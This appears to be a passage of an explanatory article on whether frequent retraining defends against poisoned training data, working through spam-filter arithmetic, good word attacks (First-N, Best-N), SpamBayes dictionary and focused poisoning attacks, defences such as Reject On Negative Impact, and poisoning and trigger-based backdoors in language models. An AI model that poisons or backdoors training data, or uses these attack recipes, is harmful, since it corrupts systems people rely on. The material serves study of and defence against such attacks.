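# Frequent retraining as a defence against poisoned training data, from spam filters to large AI models

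## How spam filters learn, and what poisoning and retraining mean

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone plants examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data. Operators of spam filters, malware detectors and language models all retrain because the world changes and a model fitted to last year's data gradually goes out of date. Retraining may remove the effects of an attack, but it may also introduce a new one, because newer data usually come from somewhere attackers can reach, such as an inbox or the public web.

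According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on a spam filter followed in 2008. Spam filters are still the easiest way to see how poisoning works, because the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From word counts to a verdict

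A classic spam filter starts with mail already sorted into spam and legitimate piles, and counts how often each word appears in each pile. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) explains the two usual ways of turning these counts into probabilities. The filter can divide the number of messages containing the word by the number of messages in the pile, or divide the word's total occurrences by the total number of words in the pile. The first method gives P(word|spam), the chance that a spam message contains the word, when applied to the spam pile, and P(word|legitimate) when applied to the legitimate pile.

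A message has many words, so the filter needs a way to combine them. A *naive Bayes* filter assumes that, within each pile, the presence of one word gives no information about the presence of any other. This is plainly false of real language ("credit" and "card" travel together), hence "naive", but it allows the filter to multiply the separate probabilities. The odds that a message is spam then equal the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail, multiplied by one further ratio for each word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the form that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), use:

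score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word|spam) / P(word|legitimate)]

Each logarithm in the sum is the *weight* of one word. A word commoner in spam has a positive weight, a word commoner in legitimate mail has a negative one, and a word equally common in both has a weight of zero. The filter adds everything up and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. (A word that had only ever appeared in spam would get an infinite weight, so in practice filters add a small amount to every count.)

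Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and then receives the message "cheap pills meeting". The counts here are invented, and for simplicity the filter uses only the words the message contains.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 200 | 20 | 10 | +2.30 |
| pills | 150 | 5 | 30 | +3.40 |
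| meeting | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The piles are equal in size, so the first term of the score is log 1, or zero. The three weights add up to about 2.7, which means odds of 15 to 1 that the message is spam. If the operator has set the threshold at 2.2, or odds of 9 to 1, the filter blocks the message.

A filter can make two kinds of error: a *false positive* is a legitimate message that it blocks, and a *false negative* is a spam message that it delivers. The false positive rate is the fraction of legitimate mail that is blocked, and the false negative rate is the fraction of spam that is delivered. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 3, the filter would deliver the message above and a good deal of other spam, but it would block fewer legitimate messages. Because of this trade-off, a single accuracy figure is of little use for judging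 a filter, and Lowd and Meek fix the false positive rate before comparing false negatives.

Naive Bayes is one way to set the weights. Logistic regression, which spam researchers often call a maximum entropy filter, also scores a message with weights and a threshold, but it chooses the weights that best predict the labels of the training messages.

### Changing the message or changing the filter

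A spammer who wants "cheap pills meeting" delivered can change the message. Suppose "agenda" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a weight of −2.30. Adding it lowers the message's score to about 0.4, and the message passes. This is *evasion*, which means altering an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. Padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail is called a *good word attack*.

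The spammer can instead change the filter. Suppose the spammer gets 180 harmless-looking messages containing "cheap" into the legitimate pile before the next round of training. "Cheap" now appears in 200 of 1,180 legitimate messages, and its weight drops from 2.30 to about 0.17. The other terms shift slightly, and the original message's score falls to about 0.7, so it gets through with its wording unchanged. This is called *poisoning*, which means placing data in a training set so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

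Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) make the same distinction in *The security of machine learning*, calling attacks that only exploit the trained filter "exploratory" and attacks that influence its training "causative". In one of their causative examples, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends a decoy, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which is innocent but uses nearly the same words. A filter that counts single words can hardly tell the two apart, so if it learns the decoy as legitimate, it will tend to pass the spam. The filter has to retrain on the decoy before the real campaign starts for the plan to work.

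Poisoning can also aim to cause false positives. In another of Barreno and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker sends obvious spam stuffed with everyday words. The recipient or the filter correctly labels every one of these messages as spam, but the filter then learns to treat the everyday words as signs of spam and starts to misfile legitimate email.

The boundary between evasion and poisoning can blur in practice because an evasive message may later enter the filter's training set. Its effect there depends largely on its label. If a user reports "cheap pills meeting agenda" as spam, the filter treats "agenda" as stronger evidence of spam, and adding that word starts to become less useful to the spammer. If the message is labelled legitimate, "cheap" and "pills" lose weight, and the evasion becomes a kind of poisoning that helps the spammer. Older writing on spam also blurs the terms. Graham-Cumming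 uses "poisoning" for adding words to spam, whether the aim is to get that spam delivered or to spoil the filter's counts. In the stricter vocabulary, the first aim is evasion.

### What a poisoner may be after

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. In *indiscriminate* poisoning, the attacker tries to raise the model's overall error rate. For example, an attacker might make a spam filter block so much real mail that its users switch it off. In *targeted* poisoning, the attacker tries to cause errors only on particular inputs. A firm might, for instance, want a spam filter to block one rival's bid.

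A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. NIST traces the idea to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards assigned any image with the patch to it. The attacker must therefore alter the training data first and the input later. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase.

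This distinction affects whether routine maintenance will catch the problem. NIST points out that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, because the whole model gets worse. A backdoored model may still score well on ordinary test data, which don't contain the trigger. Researchers therefore report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

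Attackers also differ in what they control. Some can choose labels as well as examples. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. This is a realistic assumption for malware detection, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing service, and antivirus software then labels it. The *attacker's share* is the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls, not the number of poisoned items. A hundred planted messages make up 10% of a thousand messages but 0.01% of a million.

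### Choices in a refit

A *refit* is one round of retraining on an updated data set, by any method. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page for SpamBayes, a free spam filter, recommends training on recent mail because both the look of spam and the user's interests change. Operators can update a model slightly with every new example, or they can store new examples in a buffer and train a new model from it after a fixed interval or when performance falls below a set level. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) calls the second method periodic retraining.

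*Retraining from scratch* takes nothing from the old model; a neural network, for example, starts again with random weights. *Continued training* starts with the old model's weights and adjusts them to the new data. For a naive Bayes filter that keeps all its data, the two methods give practically the same result, because adding this week's counts to last week's gives the same totals as counting everything again. But a neural network's final weights depend on its starting weights, so something the old model learned might remain after continued training.

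The operator also has to choose whether a refit uses all past data or only a *training window*, the data from a recent period. Stalwart, a mail server with a logistic regression filter, has both a window and continued training. By default, it updates the existing model every 12 hours with the samples that have arrived since the last update. It stores samples for 180 days in case an administrator wants to retrain on them, perhaps to remove the influence of outdated mail. A poisoned message is therefore gone from the store after 180 days, but its effect can remain in the model until an administrator retrains from the store.

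Then somebody, or something, has to pick the messages and label them. The manual for SpamAssassin's *sa-learn*, the training tool of a long-established filter, covers the main options:

- The user keeps nearly all mail in sorted piles and periodically retrains on them. This gives the best results and takes the most work.
- The filter trains on its own verdicts. Graham-Cumming calls the automatic version "train-on-everything" mode: the filter classifies a message, believes itself, and learns from it. SpamAssassin does not support training its Bayesian component on that component's own verdicts, because its developers' experiments went badly.
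- The filter learns from labels that a separate set of rules supplies. SpamAssassin does this by default, though the manual recommends some hand-sorted mail as well.
- After a small initial round, the filter trains only on messages it got wrong. This works, but takes longer to reach the same quality.

An attacker's task depends on where the filter gets its labels. If the filter trains on its own classifications, it also learns from any message it misclassifies. If it relies on user reports, as Stalwart mostly does, the attacker has to mislead users or pose as one. Lowd and Meek mention in passing that users may mislabel mail maliciously as well as by accident. A filter built on counts can correct such mistakes. SpamAssassin records what it has learned from each message, so when a user corrects a label, it can remove the message's old contribution and relearn it under the new label. This is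 possible because learning only adds to the counts, whereas removing the effect of a single web page from a neural network is harder.

### The same choices in a language model

Developers of large language models face these choices at several stages, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes as pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. *Fine-tuning* teaches the model to do as asked, using a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In *alignment*, developers collect human preferences between responses and train the model to produce the kind people prefer, sometimes using a second model that predicts those preferences. Training on user feedback is the closest equivalent to a spam filter's report button. Pretraining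 from scratch is too expensive to repeat often, so developers can use *continued pretraining*, which trains an existing model further on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six openly available models, then fine-tuned two of them and trained those two on preferences. They used web pages collected after each model's cutoff date, although only about 30–40% of the addresses in each crawl had never appeared in an earlier one. Developers can also mix older data back in, which is called *replay* and is the counterpart of a longer training window. Researchers can test such schedules on *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark that trains a model on 114 successive web crawls, one at a time.

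Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages. In one of NIST's examples, an attacker buys a web domain that appears in a published list of training pages and replaces its content. An attacker might also contribute poisoned data to the instruction sets and preference ratings that developers gather from large numbers of people. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's public chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning. Tay was meant to pick up language from the people who talked to it, and it picked up offensive statements.

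Graham-Cumming wrote in 2006 that Lowd and Meek had shown retraining to be effective against all the attacks they studied, "even when the retraining data had been poisoned". This sentence has been widely repeated, although retraining on poisoned data sounds like a risky way to remove an attack. Is the claim true, and does it also hold for AI models that developers retrain periodically?

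## The view that retraining neutralises the attack

A spammer profits from a trick only by using it, and each use gives the filter's operator another example of it. When a campaign pads its spam with "agenda" and reaches thousands of inboxes, every report from a recipient makes the word less useful after the next refit. Larger campaigns leave more evidence. Retraining also seems to take less effort than evading the filter, because the operator runs the same training program on newer mail while the spammer has to find new words.

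The operator doesn't have to understand the attack, notice the padding or write a rule against it, as long as the messages enter the training set with the right labels. This is the strongest argument for retraining as a defence. The main evidence for it is an experiment by Lowd and Meek, who built attacks that made two ordinary filters nearly useless and then retrained the filters.

### The filters and the attacks

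The mail came from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, where volunteers labelled some of the messages they received as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained on 500,000 messages from before 1 May 2004 and tested on 10,000 sent to different users the following week. Their filters used just under 290,000 features, mostly words, along with details from the message headers.

Each volunteer had labelled too few messages for a personal filter, so the researchers trained one naive Bayes filter and one maximum entropy filter for everybody. A shared filter makes the attacker's job easier. Graham-Cumming quotes Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian filtering, who argued in 2002 that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the jargon of work, which a spammer can't guess. But a filter that serves all of Hotmail has a single set of innocent words, which work on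 every inbox.

Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate would be too high in practice, but part of it arose because volunteers had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. Lowering the rate to 5% made the filters easier to attack. At the 10% setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so it was clearly better on ordinary mail.

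The researchers compared attacks by the number of added words needed to bring the blocked spam message with the median score below the threshold. Adding that many words gets about half of the blocked spam through.

In a *passive* attack, the spammer guesses the words and gets no feedback. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained random words that the filters had come to associate them with spam. Very common English words helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer can find them by comparing a public text collection with an archive of spam. With the best collection for each filter, 112 words were enough to beat naive Bayes and 149 to beat maximum entropy. But the best collection for one filter was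 the worst for the other, and a passive attacker can't tell which filter is in use.

An *active* attacker can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them, for example by opening an account on the service. The attacker first finds a message right at the filter's threshold by taking a legitimate message and changing it one word at a time, removing its original words and then adding words from a spam message, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, with the first just below the threshold and the second just above it.

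The simpler of the two active methods, *First-N*, adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that the filter just blocks. If the message now passes, the word is a good one, and the attacker keeps going until the list is long enough. *Best-N* also looks for the strongest good words. It first adds a spammy word to the borderline message, which pushes the score up, and then tries the good words again. Only a good word with a larger weight than the spammy one can bring the message back under the threshold. By repeating this with different spammy words, the attacker narrows the list to the heaviest good words. The cheapest ways of getting half of the blocked spam through were these:

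| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but an attacker could get the typical spam message past it by adding nine words. Its weights cover a wider range than those of naive Bayes, and its most negative feature alone supplied 63% of the score reduction that the median spam message needed, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

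Lowd and Meek point out that whether nine words are worth almost 70,000 test messages depends on the size of the target. A spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter can justify sending 100,000 tests, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### The retraining test

Lowd and Meek found problems with every other defence they considered. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers can bury the words in plausible sentences. It could give inconsistent answers near the threshold to confuse an active attacker, but the attacker would send more tests and real users would suffer the extra errors. Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining "the only one we have found to be effective".

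They split the 10,000 test messages at random into 5,000 for retraining and 5,000 for measuring the result. In the retraining half, they left the legitimate mail alone and disguised each spam message by adding words one at a time, at random, from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found. They stopped as soon as the message got past the filter, so that it would contain as few telltale words as possible. If it was still blocked after 100 words, they used the original message.

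Five thousand new messages have little influence beside 500,000 old ones, so Lowd and Meek duplicated the new ones before adding them to the training set. They tried between one and 100 copies and kept whichever number gave the best results on disguised and ordinary test mail combined. At 100 copies, the new messages would make up half the training data.

The results below are changes in the amount of spam blocked, relative to what the original filter blocked when there was no attack.

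| Filter | Word list | Original filter, attacked | Retrained filter, no attack | Retrained filter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First-N | −62.52% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Best-N | −87.22% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| Maximum entropy | First-N | −99.76% | +0.60% | +0.30% |
| Maximum entropy | Best-N | −99.94% | +0.90% | −0.15% |

Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 62.5% and 99.9%. After retraining, the largest loss was 0.15%, and in the other three cases the filter blocked at least as much disguised spam as it had originally blocked undisguised spam. The maximum entropy filter, which had lost nearly all its ability to block spam, recovered about as well as naive Bayes.

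Two features of the design inflate these numbers slightly. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies by looking at test data, which an operator can't do with mail that hasn't arrived. The retraining half also came from the same week and group of users as the test half, so some of the small gains on ordinary mail may come from fresher data. Neither feature could account for a recovery from −99.94% to −0.15%, so for the kind of attack they tested, the effect is real and very large.

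### Why the added words stop working

Most of this follows from how a naive Bayes filter calculates a word's weight. In an invented example, a filter has learned from 250,000 spam messages and 250,000 legitimate ones, and "agenda" appears in 500 of the spam messages and 5,000 of the legitimate ones. The word is ten times as common in legitimate mail, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or −2.30. When a message contains the word, the filter divides the odds that it is spam by ten.

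Now a spammer starts using "agenda", and the operator collects 250 disguised messages that contain it. The result depends on how many copies go into the training set and whether they are labelled as spam or as legitimate mail.

| Training data | Spam with "agenda" | Legitimate mail with "agenda" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 500 of 250,000 | 5,000 of 250,000 | −2.30 |
| 250 messages added as spam, one copy each | 750 of 250,250 | 5,000 of 250,000 | −1.90 |
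| The same messages as spam, 100 copies each | 25,500 of 275,000 | 5,000 of 250,000 | +1.53 |
| The same messages as legitimate, 100 copies each | 500 of 250,000 | 30,000 of 275,000 | −4.00 |

A single copy of each message barely moves the weight, because the old data far outnumber the new. With 100 copies of each, or 25,000 additional spam messages, the weight changes sign. "Agenda" then multiplies the odds of spam by about 4.6, so a spammer who keeps using it is more likely to be caught. The weight reaches zero at roughly 4,600 added messages, so about 19 copies of each would have been enough to remove the word's effect.

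Retraining also makes the word count against those 5,000 legitimate messages about agendas. In a dictionary attack, a spammer causes this side effect deliberately, loading spam with ordinary vocabulary to make a filter block real mail. In the Hotmail test, the copied messages included untouched legitimate mail from the same week, which would have offset some of the damage. Lowd and Meek report how much spam the retrained filters blocked, but not how much legitimate mail. If they reset the thresholds to keep false positives at 10%, as they did when comparing filters elsewhere in the paper, a serious side effect would have reduced the amount of spam blocked, and there was no such drop.

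The last row has the same messages and number of copies as the row above, with only the label changed. The refit now strengthens the attack, and "agenda" divides the odds by about 55 instead of ten. Duplicating recent mail speeds up the damage when the labels are wrong as much as it speeds up the recovery when they are right.

### Where the word "poisoned" came from

In the Hotmail test, the disguised messages were correctly labelled as spam in the training set, and nobody planted anything in the legitimate mail. The imaginary spammer was trying only to get mail delivered, not to influence the retraining. Today this attack would be called evasion, and the experiment measured how well a filter recovers from it after retraining on labelled examples.

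Graham-Cumming called the retraining data "poisoned" because he used the word broadly. For him, a message padded with good words was poisoned whatever the spammer's aim, and so was a training set containing such messages. In that sense, his sentence is a fair description of the test.

A general encyclopedia later repeated the sentence almost word for word, in an entry that defines Bayesian poisoning broadly, as an attempt to degrade a filter's effectiveness. Lowd and Meek did not test an attacker who tampers with the training data, but a reader who knows that data poisoning now means corrupting a training set will naturally conclude that they did, and that retraining fixed the problem anyway. Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge, who worked on the same attack a few years later, class it as exploratory, the term for attacks that leave training alone. They write in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical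 Spam Filters with Instance Differentiation* that the spammer behind it "has no intention to influence or alter the training process".

The summary also overstates which attacks were tested. Graham-Cumming says retraining prevents "all the attack types", but Lowd and Meek tested it only against the two active attacks, which they considered the most dangerous, and not against the passive ones. This overstatement matters less than the first. Words that a spammer guesses from newspapers should lose their value after retraining in the same way as words found by testing, since the filter's arithmetic doesn't depend on where the words came from.

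Graham-Cumming himself thought denying spammers feedback was just as vital as retraining, because active attacks are impossible without it. He advised suppressing delivery errors and blocking the remote images that reveal when someone has opened a message. This is good advice for a private mail server, but it is harder to follow on a public service, where a spammer can open an account and check the inbox.

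### New words against a retrained filter

Lowd and Meek were more cautious than their readers. They call their retraining work preliminary and describe it as one plausible scenario. They say the real effect will depend on how often attacks come and how quickly labelled mail arrives. Most of all, it depends on whether retraining outpaces the spammers. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can finish retraining before spammers come up with fresh lists of good words.

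Lowd and Meek's experiment couldn't test that hope, because it ended once the filter had retrained. First-N and Best-N search the original filter for good words, and the filter then retrains on spam that contains those words, but Lowd and Meek describe no new search against the retrained filter. A real spammer whose mail stopped arriving would presumably search again, and there would be more good words to find, because the dictionary had 23,000 words with some weight in the filters and the retraining mail drew on a list of 1,000.

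It is hard to say how much the second search would yield. Best-N looks for the heaviest words first, so the next list should be weaker, and each refit would leave the spammer less time to make 60,000 or more test messages worthwhile. But First-N needs far fewer tests. In more than 60% of trials it found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 tests, and a spammer can send many of them at once, so an operator who retrains every month might still be exposed for most of the month.

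Later experiments supported the original finding but did not close this gap. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, used about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. They camouflaged spam by inserting parts of legitimate messages instead of separate words. According to Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, the accuracy of four filters fell from as high as 98% on normal mail to between 50% and 75% on the camouflaged messages. Webb and his colleagues then trained the filters on an equal mix of normal and camouflaged mail, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam, and accuracy on camouflaged messages improved.

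Jorgensen and colleagues also ran a test that looks more like routine maintenance. They sorted 36,674 messages by date, cut them into 11 batches, and trained on each batch before testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batches. They fixed precision at 90%, so nine in ten blocked messages were spam, and measured recall, the fraction of spam that the filter caught. With no attacked mail in the training data, the heaviest attack cut the recall of a logistic regression filter from 98.6% to 56.7%. When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, recall under the same attack was 32.1% higher than without them. Once they had added 30, extra good words in a test message made the filter *more* likely to catch it, as with "agenda" at +1.53.

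Retraining on spam with ten added words works surprisingly well against spam with 500, but all the words came from the same list of 1,000. If 1,000 training messages each contain ten words picked at random from that list, each word appears in about ten messages, so the training data covers nearly the whole list. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that retraining helps only when the new spam contains the same good words as the training spam. They repeat this after an extreme test in which the attacker knew exactly which words the filter used and added every good one to every spam message. Recall fell below 6% for all three conventional filters. Adding the same words to the training spam completely undid the attack for every filter except naive Bayes, but they note that in practice there is no guarantee that the words will be the same.

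They had a reason to stress this, since they were proposing an alternative. Their best method sorts the words of a message into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, and blocks the message if any one group looks like spam. Added good words end up in a separate group, so they can't offset the spam-like ones. With 500 added words and no attacked mail in training, the method's recall fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. It also failed against the attacker with perfect knowledge, though less badly. A spam filter can therefore resist a lot of padding without frequent retraining, but an operator has to replace the existing filter to get that benefit, which retraining doesn't require.

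### Retraining against simulated attacks

An operator can also give the spammer those extra turns in advance. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a procedure in which the defender plays both sides. It needs a program, which they call an oracle, that takes the current filter and a spam message and returns the best disguise for that message. The defender then repeats four steps:

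1. Train the filter on the current training set.
2. Ask the oracle for the best disguise of each original spam message against this filter.
3. Add every disguise that isn't already in the training set, with the label "spam".
4. Go back to the first step, and stop when a round produces no new disguises.

Each round includes a search for fresh weaknesses in the newly trained filter, the step missing from the Hotmail test. If the number of possible disguises is finite, the loop must eventually end. In the experiments, it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

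Li and colleagues prove something about the filter that comes out. Training normally minimises a total loss, a sum of penalties for getting messages wrong, plus a charge for large weights. What the defender really cares about is the *adversarial risk*, which replaces each spam message by its best disguise:

adversarial risk = loss on legitimate messages + loss on the best disguise of each spam message + charge for large weights

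Adversarial risk is hard to minimise directly, because the best disguises change whenever the filter does. The proof avoids this problem by considering the point when the loop stops. The last round produced no new disguises, so the best disguise of every spam message against the final filter must already be in the training set. The training loss therefore includes the loss on each of those disguises, along with the losses on the original messages and on all the disguises from earlier rounds. None of these losses is negative, so the additional ones can't reduce the total. The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the final filter's adversarial risk, and so also on the lowest adversarial risk that any filter could achieve. Retraining lowers this bound by reducing the training loss.

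Suppose an attacker has disguised one spam message in three ways over the rounds, and the final filter's losses are 0.1 on the original and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on the disguises. The training loss adds all four, giving 0.7. The attacker can use only one disguise, so this message contributes at most 0.3 to the adversarial risk. The ceiling may therefore be well above the actual risk, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will be small.

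The experiments suggest that the risk is often small in practice. On the Enron collection, a public set of corporate email, Li and colleagues compared ordinary and retrained versions of logistic regression, a support vector machine (another classifier that can work with weights and a threshold) and a small neural network. The ordinary versions did much worse when messages were easy for the attacker to disguise, while the retrained ones performed almost equally well however easy or hard disguise was. On a small version of the problem with 30 features, retraining performed almost as well as a method that minimises adversarial risk directly but can't handle many more features. Retraining also helped against human attackers. In an earlier study, volunteers had tried to rewrite ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. A filter retrained on a statistical model of the volunteers'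 behaviour caught more of their actual attempts, though the volunteers were much weaker attackers than the automated ones.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, most of which Li and colleagues state clearly. The oracle must find the attacker's best move. It can do this exactly for a filter that adds up weights, given a suitable measure of the effort needed to change a message, if features such as word frequencies can vary continuously. For many other models an exact search is too hard, and a real attacker may find a disguise that the oracle missed. Li and colleagues prove a weaker, probabilistic version of the bound for an oracle that searches repeatedly from random starting points. The defender must also keep every disguise that the loop adds. Removing some of them to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail voids the guarantee. By the same logic, a training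 window that lets old attacks expire would also void it.

The theorem also depends on a more basic condition, that the attacker cannot tamper with the training set. Li and colleagues let the attacker reword a message without limit after the filter has been trained, but not add messages to the training set or change their labels. The procedure disguises the messages that the training set marks as spam and adds each disguised version as spam, so if an original label is wrong, the new labels are wrong too. The theorem makes the case for retraining against evasion much stronger than the Hotmail test could, but it gives no protection against a spammer who can get a message into the training set labelled as legitimate.

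## The view that retraining lets poison in

A spammer can do harm even when every message is labelled correctly. Around 2008, security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein, argued that retraining on incoming data is itself a weak point because it lets outsiders write part of the training set. Learning methods usually assume that future data will resemble the training data. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) points out that an attacker who supplies some of the training data or some of the future data can break that assumption.

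The attacker needs little access. The Berkeley group assumes only that the attacker can send mail that the victim will later train on. This is true if the operator trains on all incoming mail. It is also true if the operator sorts the mail by hand, because the attack messages are spam and a careful person will label them as spam. An operator who trains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, but the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Barreno doubts that any but the most sophisticated users could tell which spam messages would damage a filter, so inspecting the training mail is unlikely to help much.

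### An attack made of correctly labelled spam

The group's main test, in 2008, was on the SpamBayes filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on everyone's mail. They also assume that the attacker can choose the body of a message but not its headers, and that every attack message enters the training set as spam. The attacker wants the filter to misfile so much legitimate mail that people stop using it.

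SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

word score = s / (s + l)

Here *s* is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word, and *l* is the fraction of legitimate messages that contain it. A word scores 0 if it appears only in legitimate mail, 1 if it appears only in spam, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both. The filter then moves each score towards a default value, strongly for words it has rarely seen and hardly at all for others. To judge a message, it takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and uses a statistical test to combine the rest into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

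Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker then adds 101 spam messages that each contain the whole dictionary. The table shows how the scores change for three words that had never appeared in spam before the attack. The counts are invented, and the scores leave out the small pull towards the default.

| Legitimate messages with the word | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
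|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The word that appeared in 50 legitimate messages was good evidence that a message was legitimate, but now it counts mildly towards spam. Rarer words shift further towards spam, because a hundred new spam messages outnumber a handful of old legitimate ones.

Adding a word to the attack message raises that word's spam score without raising any other word's, and a higher word score can never lower a message's score. The best attack message therefore contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might use. An attacker who knows only what language the victim writes in can approximate this by sending a dictionary.

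Nelson and colleagues tried two word lists in attacks on inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on Enron email. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other contained the 90,000 most common words in posts to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. With the Usenet list, 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in real messages.

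The 1% figure understates the attacker's strength, because each attack message was very long. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written about 86% of the words in the training set. A mail server that refused such long messages would presumably stop this version, though Nelson and colleagues expect that an attack using a shorter list of frequent words would be nearly as effective.

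Their second attack needs far fewer words because it aims at a single message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid out of the victim's inbox sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. The researchers simulated this by picking 20 legitimate messages as targets and letting the attacker guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and an original inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. In a later version with a larger inbox, Barreno found that knowing half the words changed the classification of every target, with three-quarters of them classified as spam.

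A partial guess works because the guessed words become much more spam-like. The words that the attacker missed become slightly less spam-like, since they now appear in a smaller fraction of the enlarged spam pile, but this decrease is too small to cancel the increase.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, which they call *Reject On Negative Impact*. It measures what a message does to the filter before letting it into the training set:

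1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail to train on, and another 50 to test on.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results. If the new message does too much harm, leave it out.

The researchers tested the method on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those two numbers would have caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

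The method works so well here because a dictionary message contains words from practically every legitimate message, so its damage shows up whichever 50 the defender draws. Its influence is also very large because the training set has only 20 other messages. But small samples are noisy, and even a single ordinary spam message could reduce the filter's correct verdicts by more than four. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones.

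The same test failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one message that hasn't arrived yet, but the defender can only measure the effect on mail already received. If none of the 50 test messages resembles the rival's bid, training on the attack message doesn't make the filter classify them much less accurately, so the attack message passes. Drawing more test messages wouldn't solve this unless some of them resembled the target.

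### Why correct labels healed one filter and harmed another

In Lowd and Meek's Hotmail experiment, retraining on disguised spam that was correctly labelled restored the filters almost completely. In the SpamBayes experiment, the attack mail was also correctly labelled, but training on it made the filter useless. In both experiments, training led the filters to treat words that had appeared mainly in legitimate mail as evidence of spam.

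Part of the answer is that the two attackers wanted different things. A spammer who pads messages with "agenda" depends on the word's innocence, so the adjustment defeats the attack. The sender of a dictionary *wants* "agenda" to look like spam, so the same adjustment completes it. This still doesn't explain why the Hotmail filters escaped serious side effects, since their legitimate users also wrote about agendas. The experiments differed in several other ways:

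| | Hotmail test | SpamBayes dictionary test |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to each attack message | At most 100, from a list of 1,000 | About 90,000 or more |
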